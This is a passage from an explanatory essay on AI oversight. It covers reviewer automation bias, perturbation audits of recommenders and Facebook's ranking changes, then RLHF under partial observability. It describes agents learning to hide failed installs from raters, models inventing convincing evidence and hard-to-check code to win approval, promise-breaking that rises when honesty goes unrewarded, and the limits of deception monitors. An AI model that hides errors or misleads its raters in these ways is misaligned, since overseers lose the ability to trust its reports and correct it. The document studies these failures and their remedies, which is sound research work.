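Newer experiments partly support Green's first claim. Professionals in these experiments missed errors or let them stand, but the results do not show that people are incapable of oversight in every setting. The teachers, for example, corrected lenient marks from an AI about as often as those from a person. Green's second claim is about how institutions behave, which experiments on individual decisions do not test. Gaube and colleagues share the concern, warning that oversight can create an illusion of control and make scapegoats of individual overseers.

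Training reviewers may help. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people's hiring decisions mirrored the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test for subconscious bias. This is some evidence for training, but the experiment measured biased choices, not how many errors people detected. General expertise may not be enough. In the Greek study, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Monash Business School reports that the researchers are now developing training specifically on overseeing AI.

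Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires, also has limits. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If an employer gives a reviewer only 15 seconds per case, a warning from the software company will not solve the problem.

A second response is to design the oversight work better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or to make sure that borderline cases were fair. They also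 wanted clear responsibilities, more insight into the AI's decisions, a meaningful role, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve design considerations. The workshops show what overseers find motivating, but the researchers did not measure whether the resulting designs help people catch more errors.

Organisations can also seed the work with cases they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. In the sampling example, suppose managers add two such cases a day to the 20 real ones. If reviewers catch 10 of the 20 known errors they see in 10 days, the estimated detection rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. It would take about 100 days for 20 genuine errors to reach the reviewers, and nobody would know how many they had missed. Seeding also makes about one case in ten wrong instead of one in a hundred, which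 gives reviewers a reason to stay alert.

The test cases must resemble real errors, and someone has to remove them before they affect anyone. None of the experiments above tested whether seeding helps reviewers detect genuine errors, so the case for using it to improve detection is weaker than the case for using it to measure detection. But measuring detection would give agencies the kind of evidence that Green wants them to produce before they rely on human review. An agency that assumed its reviewers caught everything would learn that they take 10 days to find the first error instead of 5.

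## What can an overseer learn by changing the system and watching the response?

Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and updates its head-CT tool in the same week, and false alarms rise from 10 a day to 20. The log shows the rise but not its cause, because every scan since then has gone through both. To narrow it down, staff can run the new scanner's images through the old version of the tool. If the old version also raises about 20 false alarms a day, the rise came from the scanner or the patients. If it raises 10, the update caused the extra false alarms on these scans.

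Running the old version is a perturbation, a change someone makes to an input or component to learn how the system responds. Observation alone often cannot identify the cause of an output because the possible causes change together. A perturbation separates them by changing one and holding the others fixed.

### The operator's tools

The simplest test changes one input. To test the hiring tool that scores recorded interviews, staff could submit the same recording twice, adding background noise to the second copy. If the tool always gives the same file the same score, any drop must come from the noise. Repeating this with a few hundred recordings would show how large the effect usually is and whether it is worse for some accents. Outsiders with black-box access can run these tests too.

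To find out where in the tool the error arises, the operator has to switch off or replace a component and rerun every later step. For instance, the operator could replace the automatic transcript of a noisy interview with one typed by a person, then rerun the later steps so that the scoring model receives the new transcript. If the score recovers, the error arose during transcription.

A recommender system's logs contain users' reactions only to items the system selected. Operators can learn how users respond to other items by inserting a few at random.

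An operator releasing a new version can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old one, which makes the release a randomised experiment, or A/B test. If complaints rise by 20% in both groups, the update is probably not the cause. Comparing all users before and after the release would not have shown this.

The operator can also roll back the update, restoring the old version for everyone. The main purpose is to stop harm, but a rollback can also help show whether the update caused a fault. If the fault disappears after the rollback and returns when the operator reinstalls the update, the update probably caused it. A rollback requires a saved copy of the old version and its settings, and it does not undo what the new version has already done to users or to the data that later models learn from.

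### Why was *Mary Poppins* missing?

Switching off one component at a time can mislead when several components lead to the same output. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *FunnelAudit* with a film recommender they built from published designs and real viewing histories. *Mary Poppins* (1964) is not among the ten films shown to one user, and the researchers ask which components are responsible.

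The recommender has nine retrieval routes, which are separate methods that each propose up to 200 films. One proposes popular films, and another, SimpleX-I2I, looks for films related to those in the user's history. A fusion step merges the nine lists and keeps 200 films. A ranking model then orders these, and the user sees the first ten.

In the fusion step, a film earns points from every route that lists it:

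points from a route = weight of the route / (60 + the film's position in its list)

If every weight is 1, first place is worth 1/61 of a point (about 0.016) and 100th place is worth 1/160 (about 0.006), so three 100th places are worth more than one first place. A route can also keep a film out without listing it, by giving points to competing films, as SimpleX-I2I does to *Mary Poppins*.

| Routes switched off | Place after fusion | Final place | On display? |
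|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87th | 15th | No |
| SimpleX-I2I | 81st | 15th | No |
| UserKNN, BPR and LightGCN-I2I | Below 200th | None | No |
| All four of these | Within the top 200 | 6th | Yes |

Switching off SimpleX-I2I alone moves *Mary Poppins* up six places in the merged list, but someone who checks only the display sees no effect. Switching off the three other routes instead removes so many of the film's points that it drops out of the 200, so it is still missing from the display, but for a different reason. If the operator then switches off SimpleX-I2I as well, competing films lose points, *Mary Poppins* returns to the 200, and the ranking model places it sixth. The model's score for the film stays the same throughout, so at least nine of the 14 films that originally ranked above it must have dropped out.

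Li and colleagues count a component as responsible if switching it off changes the outcome, either on its own or after other changes that would not alter the outcome by themselves. The degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. For SimpleX-I2I, k is 3, so the degree is 1/4.

They repeated the exercise for 258,809 user-item pairs, using data on films, beauty products and an online shop. For each pair, they computed the result of all 512 (2⁹) on-off combinations of the nine routes. One-at-a-time tests found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the cases in which a component was responsible, depending on the dataset and how the system merged its lists. Trying 128 random combinations of other changes for each component found 71% to 94% of these cases.

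A route can be responsible for an output even if it matters only when three others are off. The one-at-a-time test correctly shows that switching off SimpleX-I2I would not have brought *Mary Poppins* back for this user. But the test misleads an operator who uses it to rule a component out. If two routes both supply a harmful video, switching off either one leaves the video on display, and the operator may wrongly clear both. When a system has several routes to the same output, an unchanged output shows only that the remaining routes were enough to produce it.

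Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because each extra on-off component doubles the number of combinations. Thirty components would give more than a billion, and Li and colleagues do not claim that their method works at the scale of a commercial system. The only changes they allowed were switching off routes and, in one version, bypassing the rule that limits how many items each route contributes. For 90% to 98% of the missing items, none of these changes put them on display. The cause may lie in something they did not test, such as the ranking model.

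The answers also depend on the version of the system. In at most 2.4% of cases, changing how the system merged its lists changed whether the item appeared. But even when an item was missing under both methods, the set of responsible routes often differed. An operator who changes the merging step therefore needs to repeat the audit.

### How a complete log can still mislead

Confounding occurs when something affects both what the system does and how users respond, which makes an action look more or less effective than it is. This problem is familiar in medicine, where researchers may not know everything that influenced a doctor's choice of treatment. A recommender's operator could in principle avoid it by recording everything the system used to make each choice. However, *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that the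 problem can return when a model uses only part of that record.

An invented example shows how. Half of a platform's users are football fans, and these are the chances that a user will click on two clips:

| | Football clip | Cooking clip |
|---|---|---|
| Fans | 20% | 15% |
| Other users | 2% | 15% |

On Monday, the recommender has data on which users are football fans. It shows them the football clip and everyone else the cooking clip, apart from a few random choices. The log then shows a click rate of nearly 20% for football and 15% for cooking. That night, the engineers decide that tracking fans is too much trouble and train a simpler model without that data. Because football has the higher click rate in the log, the new model shows it to everyone on Tuesday. The click rate falls to 11%, while showing everyone the cooking clip would have given 15%.

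The log did record which users were fans, so to estimate how football would do with everyone, the engineers should have calculated a rate for each group and weighted it by the group's share of users: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. Merkov and colleagues derive this correction in general form. The correction is unnecessary if the system that produced the log did not use the ignored information, so the same training method can work one week and fail the next.

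Adding and dropping information about users in this way is part of feature engineering, the routine work of choosing what a model takes into account. In a simulation by Merkov and colleagues, the click rate fell on the first day after such a change and recovered the next day, because the model trained only on the previous day's log. An engineer who looked only at the first day might have blamed the simpler model for a fault in its training data.

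An A/B test can prolong this confounding, even when users are randomly assigned, if both versions learn from a combined log. Suppose version A ignores who the fans are and version B uses that information. Version A then learns from B's choices and stays confounded for as long as the test runs, which makes B look better than it would against a version A that had learned from its own users. Training each version only on its own log fixes this but leaves each with less data.

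Modular design causes a similar problem. One team may build a model that predicts clicks, while another builds one that predicts which clicks lead to sales. If the teams use different information about users, each model leaves out something that affected what the combined system showed. For separate decisions, such as whether to show a recommendation and which one to show, Merkov and colleagues suggest fitting one joint model first and then simplifying it.

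Their evidence consists of causal arguments and simulations with artificial users. It shows that ordinary engineering practices can cause confounding, but the title's claim that confounding is "pervasive" is based on how common those practices are, not on a measurement of real systems.

### What random insertions reveal about ordinary logs

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used KuaiRand, a public dataset from a short-video platform, to measure how far an ordinary log differs from a randomised one. When a user requested a list of videos, the platform sometimes replaced one of them with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The data therefore include reactions to both recommended and randomly selected videos.

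Zhang and colleagues compared the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in both logs over 17 days in 2022. The average watch ratio (the share of a video that the user watched) was 0.336 in the ordinary log and 0.133 for random insertions. Someone who used the ordinary log to predict the average watch ratio for randomly chosen videos would therefore overestimate it by a factor of 2.5.

The ordinary log did better at ranking categories of video. The rank correlation between the two logs was 0.78, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, and they shared seven of their top ten categories. But for clicks the correlation was 0.44. The ordinary log's reliability therefore depends on whether the operator needs a level or a ranking, and on which behaviour they are measuring.

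A short period of random insertion can also correct later figures. For each category, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the logs in late April and subtracted it from the ordinary average for early May, which reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025. Subtracting a single overall gap from every category left an error of 0.053.

These results come from one platform, and the comparison covers only about half of the ordinary log's users, those who had watched at least five categories. Even with users and videos matched, the same person may have seen the two kinds of video at different times, in different moods or at different places in the list, so the gap between 0.336 and 0.133 does not measure the recommender's skill alone.

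### Facebook and the "angry" reaction

Facebook introduced emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" in 2016, and its ranking formula later counted each one as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021), drawing on press coverage of internal documents, reports that an employee asked whether the extra weight would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

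That finding was a correlation, so it showed what kind of post attracted anger but not how much less of that content users would see if the formula stopped giving anger extra weight. Facebook could find that out only by changing the formula. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, staff proposed lowering the weight of reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. In 2020 it cut the weight of reactions to one and a half times that of a like, and that September it set the weight of "angry" to zero.

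Nieman Lab reports that the data scientists afterwards found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users stayed as active as before, so the feared loss of engagement did not occur.

This supports the view that the weight had been helping harmful posts spread, but it does not isolate the effect of "angry", because the September overhaul also changed the weights of other reactions. Nieman Lab does not report the size of the reductions, or whether the data scientists compared randomised groups or only compared results from before and after the change.

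The same documents describe a correction that was sometimes too weak. When Facebook's systems classified a post as bad, they could halve its ranking score. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to keep them at the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." The failure was visible in the posts' positions in the feed, but a record of demotions alone would have shown the safeguard operating.

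The public learned of this through a leak. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed the documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Congress also received them. News organisations reported on the "angry" weight in October 2021, about 13 months after Facebook had set it to zero.

### Harm, delay and adaptation

Some changes expose people to a version of the system that the operator has reason to think is worse. Facebook had 2.8 billion monthly users in December 2020, so keeping even 1% of them on the old weights would have left 28 million people with the more harmful feed. Using a smaller group or an early stopping rule reduces the harm. Operators can avoid it entirely by rerunning recorded cases, as Li and colleagues did, because no user sees the altered lists. But then they can't learn how users would have responded to those lists. Hospital staff can safely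 test a changed scan tool on old images, but randomly hiding its alarms from radiologists could lead to deaths.

Other effects take longer to appear than the test lasts. In the invented recommender from the first section, a user who starts with clicking at 1 loses 0.10 of wellbeing because of that clicking after one step and about 0.52 after 13, when the effect peaks. A test that stopped after one step would record only a fifth of the peak effect, and would need roughly 25 times as many users to detect it as reliably as a test that ran for 13. A rollback can look ineffective for the same reason. Even if clicking fell to zero at once, a user whose wellbeing was below neutral would need about 14 steps to recover half of the shortfall. Clicks do not record changes in attitudes, so detecting those changes requires longer experiments that include user surveys.

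People also adapt to a change, so its early effects may not last. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reports that Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed blamed Facebook's ranking overhaul for the success of a divisive post about race, while BuzzFeed's videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. Publishers who see such results have a reason to produce more of what spreads. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022) reports that an internal Facebook researcher found that political parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. A brief test on a small share of users gives parties and publishers little reason to change what they post, so it could easily miss this response.

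Adaptation can also weaken a correction. From late 2020, Facebook removed a growing amount of vaccine misinformation. *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) compared activity up to February 2022 with what earlier trends predicted. Anti-vaccine pages published about half as many posts as expected, and anti-vaccine groups about a third as many. Yet engagement in the groups (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) was 33% above the trend. For the pages, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether engagement had risen or fallen.

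A simulation by Broniatowski and colleagues best matched the later data when it assumed that removals moved demand to the remaining pages and groups instead of reducing it. The odds that a reaction on an anti-vaccine page was "angry" fell by half, while other reactions became more common. Facebook had stopped counting "angry" in its ranking two months before the removals began, so that change may have contributed to the drop. An overseer who tracked only the number of posts or angry reactions would have concluded that the removals were working.

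## What does a model learn when the people who rate it see only part of its work?

After Facebook changed its ranking formula, some publishers and political parties adapted to what the formula rewarded. Developers who train a language model on human ratings set up the same kind of adaptation deliberately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of the model's outputs and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate any output. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its outputs score higher. This improves the work if the raters can judge it, but under partial observability, when raters see only some of what the system did, it may only improve how the work looks.

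### A rater who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences mathematically. They model an AI agent's run as a sequence of states, s, each with a reward. The total reward is the return, G(s), which measures how good the run really was by the rater's own standards. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average return of the runs it produces. The best policy has the highest J.

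The rater never sees the states, only observations o, such as the lines of a log file. From these the rater forms a belief, B(s | o), which is the probability that a particular run lies behind the log. The apparent return of a run is an average over all the runs that the rater considers possible, weighted by this belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

The sum covers every possible run s′, and o is the log that s produced. Averaging G_obs over a policy's runs gives J_obs(π), which measures how good the policy looks.

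Raters in this model usually, but not always, pick the log that looks better. If one log's apparent return is higher by d, they pick it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where β expresses how consistent they are. When β is 1, they pick a log that looks better by 2 about 88% of the time. Lang and colleagues consider this model of raters optimistic, because real people are less rational.

Ordinary RLHF treats raters' choices as if the raters had seen everything. If it has unlimited comparisons and the same events always leave the same record in the logs, it learns G_obs instead of G and selects the policy with the highest J_obs. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that doesn't use a separate reward model, has the same problem.

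If a rater knew the agent's exact policy and its environment and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. That rater would be right on average even without reading any logs, but no one who rates AI systems meets these conditions.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error, E⁺, is how much better a run looks to a rater than it is, and the underestimation error, E⁻, is how much worse it looks. Each is zero if the rater does not make that error. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the runs of a policy π.

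Lang and colleagues use the errors to define two failures, both relative to the best policy, π*. A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than they overestimate π*, and it also looks better than π*:

Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*)

The word "deceptive" does not imply an intention here. It means that the policy scores well by producing false beliefs in the raters.

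A policy shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than they underestimate π*, but it is really worse:

Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*)

Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain the past week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The adviser learns more about the work, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

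Under their Theorem 4.5, the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if three conditions hold: the same events always leave the same log, the selected policy is not the best one, and the best policy is not among those that look best.

The proof uses the fact that every misjudgement is either an overestimate or an underestimate, so J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ for any policy. The selected policy looks better than π* but is worse, so its J_obs − J must be larger than that of π*. That requires a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻ or both. A higher Ē⁺ in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ in a policy that is worse is overjustification.

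*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument as an inequality. The gap for the selected policy must exceed the gap for π* by at least the true value lost in training. Accurate raters therefore limit the loss. If they misjudge every policy by at most 1 point on average, RLHF can lose at most 2 points of true value.

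Even the best policy can look better than it is. Lang and colleagues construct a case where this happens, so the theorem does not mean that every policy that looks better than it is must be bad.

### When does it pay to hide an error?

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, software for running calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA earns 10, and a failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5. The agent can run the CUDA installation with an option that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. The rater dislikes hidden failures and would deduct a further r points on discovering one.

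A log that confirms the drivers but does not mention CUDA can therefore mean two things. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a total of −4 − r. Let h be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). A log that reports the failure is worth −4. Hiding errors scores better than reporting them if silence looks better than a reported failure:

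1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, hiding is the better strategy for the model unless the rater is at least 83% sure that silence conceals a failure. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50%, and if r is 20, to 20%. The more a rater minds concealment, the less suspicion it takes to make hiding the worse strategy. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different values of h and r, the agents' behaviour switched where this formula predicts.

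The table shows what the agent's options are worth when r is 1, and how they look at two levels of suspicion.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value, h = 50% | Apparent value, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
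| 10% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, report errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When trying CUDA has an even chance of success, the agent should try it and report any error. A rater with 90% suspicion teaches the agent to do this, but one with 50% suspicion teaches it to hide errors, because hiding looks worth 4.5 to that rater.

More suspicion does not help when the CUDA installation will probably fail. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a rater with 90% suspicion takes the lack of CUDA output for a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects a policy of trying CUDA and reporting the errors. This policy fails nine times in ten and scores an average of 3.5 points less than stopping. Its only advantage is that the rater can see from the log that the agent is hiding nothing. If the rater is less suspicious, the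 agent again has an incentive to hide errors. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

In a second example, the agent does needless logging in a more literal sense. It installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a mathematics package. This time the default setting logs only errors, so a log with no errors can mean that NumPy installed correctly or that the agent never tried. A verbose setting confirms success, but in a long log that the rater would rather not read. A visible failure scores 0, stopping after Python scores 1, success with the verbose setting scores 5, and success with the default setting scores 6.

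If NumPy installs half the time, the default setting is worth 3 on average and the verbose one 2.5. But a rater who thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success values a silent log at 1.5. To that rater, the default setting looks worth 0.75 on average and the verbose one still 2.5, so RLHF selects the verbose one. If the rater is instead 90% sure that silence means success, a silent log looks worth 5.5, and the agent scores best by never trying to install NumPy.

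*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an assistant's action as interfering with observation if it leaves the person with less information about the true state than another available action would have. The definition doesn't depend on the assistant's motive, which is useful because an assistant can learn to hide the CUDA error just from being rewarded for not reporting it.

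### Why unlimited ratings may not be enough

Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF wrongly assumes the raters saw all of the model's work. Developers could try to correct this by including the belief B in the calculation. Lang and colleagues asked how much this would help if the developers knew B exactly and had unlimited ratings.

The ratings would reveal how valuable each log looks, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the choice of policy. But different sets of wishes can make every log look equally valuable. According to their Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ fits all the ratings as well as the true one, G, exactly when

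G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant. Some assignment of rewards to states must be able to produce G′, and for every log, G′ must average to zero under the rater's belief. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If this set contains only zero, the ratings identify what the rater wants.

The CUDA example has a large ambiguity. When CUDA installs correctly, the log is the same whether or not the agent used the option that discards errors. Suppose the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely. The true reward is 10 in either case, but rewards of 110 for success with the option and −90 for success without it also average 10, so they would produce the same ratings. An agent trained on those alternative rewards would always use the option and hide every failure. As with the invented recommender's click log, more data of the same kind would not help, but a log that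 showed the agent's commands would let the rater tell the two cases apart.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the rater cannot tell a quiet success from an agent that stopped. The ratings of other, unambiguous logs are enough to work out the value of stopping. The ratings also give the average value for the silent log, which covers both outcomes, so the value of a quiet success can be calculated from that average and the value of stopping.

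Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four cases, with r set to 1 in each. They simulated a rater's choices between possible runs, learned rewards from those choices, and computed the best policy for those rewards.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the rater's view modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Report errors |
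| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try, report errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the rater's view led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF led to it in none. Modelling the rater's view failed in the first case because of the ambiguity. The second case has the same ambiguity, so the ratings did not guarantee success, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. Their theory therefore explains two of the three successes.

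These synthetic tests use a handful of states, a simulated rater and a belief that the researchers wrote down themselves. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned returns, provided there is no ambiguity. With ambiguity, a return function that fits every rating can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would. In practice, beliefs differ between raters, and people do not hold a probability for every possible state of a computer.

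Later theory still requires a roughly correct model of the rater's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes ordinary RLHF as a case where the developers' model cannot represent what the rater really believes. The paper's guarantee of learning the right returns then fails, and the developers learn the apparent returns instead.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead real raters?

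Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect with human raters. The raters could in principle see everything they needed but had little time. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. The question was about a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and raters also saw a model's answer and its argument. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Raters earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

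The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

RLHF raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The next table gives the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, for questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

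| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before, so laziness does not explain the rise in their errors. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

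*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR 2026) is the main challenge to this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the story being discussed, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training usually could not find the right answer either, because the code cut its passages so short that, by another language model's estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information.

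Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full passages, which required a newer language model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed around 50%, the level of guessing. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to 50%. It did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or on other details of the setup.

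Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training with the other reward model or the programming experiment. The programming experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs. They think this may have encouraged dense programs that are harder to check, but they did not test the idea. So we do not know whether raters would still approve more wrong outputs after the corrected training.

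The two teams also disagree about what counts as realistic. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the limited information as part of the design, because human evaluators often lack information too. The critics reply that the 2024 paper does not mention these limits and presents the training as standard practice.

The measured increase in people's false approvals still stands, but its likely explanation has changed. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward comes from a judge without the decisive evidence, an extreme form of partial observability. It is weak evidence about RLHF in which the judge has that evidence. The corrected training fits Lang and colleagues' theory, in which the incentive to mislead disappears once the judge can see everything. But Chandna and colleagues restored the passages for both the judge and the model in training at the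 same time, so their result does not isolate the effect of what the judge sees.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback from ordinary users, rather than paid raters, has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems. User feedback can also reward flattery, as it did with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

A different kind of test suggests that long training can make a model's honesty depend more on what earns a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A copy from early in training broke an explicit promise in 24% of cases when it expected a reward for honesty and in 40% when it did not. A copy from late in training broke the promise in 9% of cases when it expected a reward for honesty, and the gap between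 the two conditions was much larger. A second test, on falsified logs, showed a similar pattern. The experiment varied what the model expected the grader to reward, not what the grader could see, so it supports only one step of the argument about partial observability.

### Giving raters a fuller view

Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few labor-intensive ratings, based on everything the agent did, with many easier ones based on a partial view. They did not test this, but their CUDA example allows a rough estimate of how many runs would need full inspection. Suppose the chance of success is 50%, suspicion is 50% and r is 1. Developers inspect a random share f of the runs in full, scoring those at their true value and the rest at their apparent value. Hiding errors then earns 4.5 − 1.5f on average and reporting them earns 3.5, so reporting earns more only if developers fully inspect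 more than two-thirds of the runs.

If the penalties are heavier, the developers can inspect fewer runs. If they inspect 10% of runs, they need to deduct a little over 17 extra points each time they find a hidden failure. They could also train only on the runs they inspect, which removes the bias but leaves much less data.

A small sample is more useful for discovering the problem than for deterring it. If experts without a time limit re-examine 125 wrong answers, they can estimate the raters' false approval rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which would be enough to notice a rise from 41% to 65%. Wen and colleagues point out that the inspection has to be thorough. Developers who glance at a few outputs may believe, for the same reasons as the raters, that the model has improved.

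Some consequences of an AI system's answer occur only after the rater has scored it, so inspecting the run cannot reveal them. *RLHS* (2025) deals with raters who mispredict how an answer will affect them later. It proposes simulating the later outcome and basing the feedback on hindsight. This gives the rater evidence about effects outside the conversation, but the evidence is only as good as the simulation.

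Raters could also question the model about the work they did not see. In the CUDA example, a truthful answer to "Did you try to install CUDA?" would tell the rater whether a log with no errors means that the model never tried or that it tried and hid the errors. But the answer is another output, and training rewards it for looking good. If the rater believes a false "no", they stop suspecting hidden errors, and hiding errors looks worth 6 points instead of 4.5. Questions therefore help only if the rater can check the answers, at least occasionally.

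Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. They tested only one method on one small model, but the result shows that a detector that catches deliberately trained deception can miss errors that arise during ordinary optimisation. Overseers can also read the model's written reasoning, though this has its own difficulties.

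AI tools can also help raters by breaking a task into smaller parts, criticising an output, debating another model or generating test cases. In Wen and colleagues' pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full benchmark averaged 34 per problem, so generated tests could expose many errors that the raters missed. However, Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such tools had not tried them on subtle, misleading errors.

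Li, Liu and colleagues train a second language model, the monitor, to search the full record of an agent's run for deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation against the record. The monitor earns c points for a correct accusation, zero for correctly reporting no deception, and −c for anything else. The agent receives its usual reward minus a multiple of the monitor's score. If the verifier is perfect and the penalty is larger than the reward gained by deception, the agent's best policy is to be honest.

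The verifier does not have to be perfect. The monitor's right answer scores at least c more than any wrong one, so verifier errors smaller than c/2 cannot make a wrong answer score higher. The penalty must still be large enough after allowing for those errors.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a role-playing task, they report results against deception that were 26.0% better than the strongest alternative's. Success without deception improved by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in an online shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was clearly less capable than the agent. This evidence is more direct than the evidence for the other remedies here, but it comes from small models and automated judges.

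People still need to inspect some runs when using this method. The monitor can reveal only what the record contains, so it too would miss a CUDA error that the software never saved. Developers also need to know how often the verifier is wrong. They can estimate its average error from a sample of its verdicts, but the guarantee depends on its largest error, which may occur in a kind of case the sample missed.

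## Can a model's written reasoning show overseers what its outputs do not?

In the CUDA example, the rater could not tell whether a log without errors concealed a failure. The rater would not have had to guess if the agent had first written, "An error would lower my score, so I'll discard the messages." Many current language models write out reasoning like this while working towards an answer or action, and the resulting text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT). A log of actions records what an agent has already done, but an agent may write its plan in a trace before carrying it out, while an overseer can still step in.

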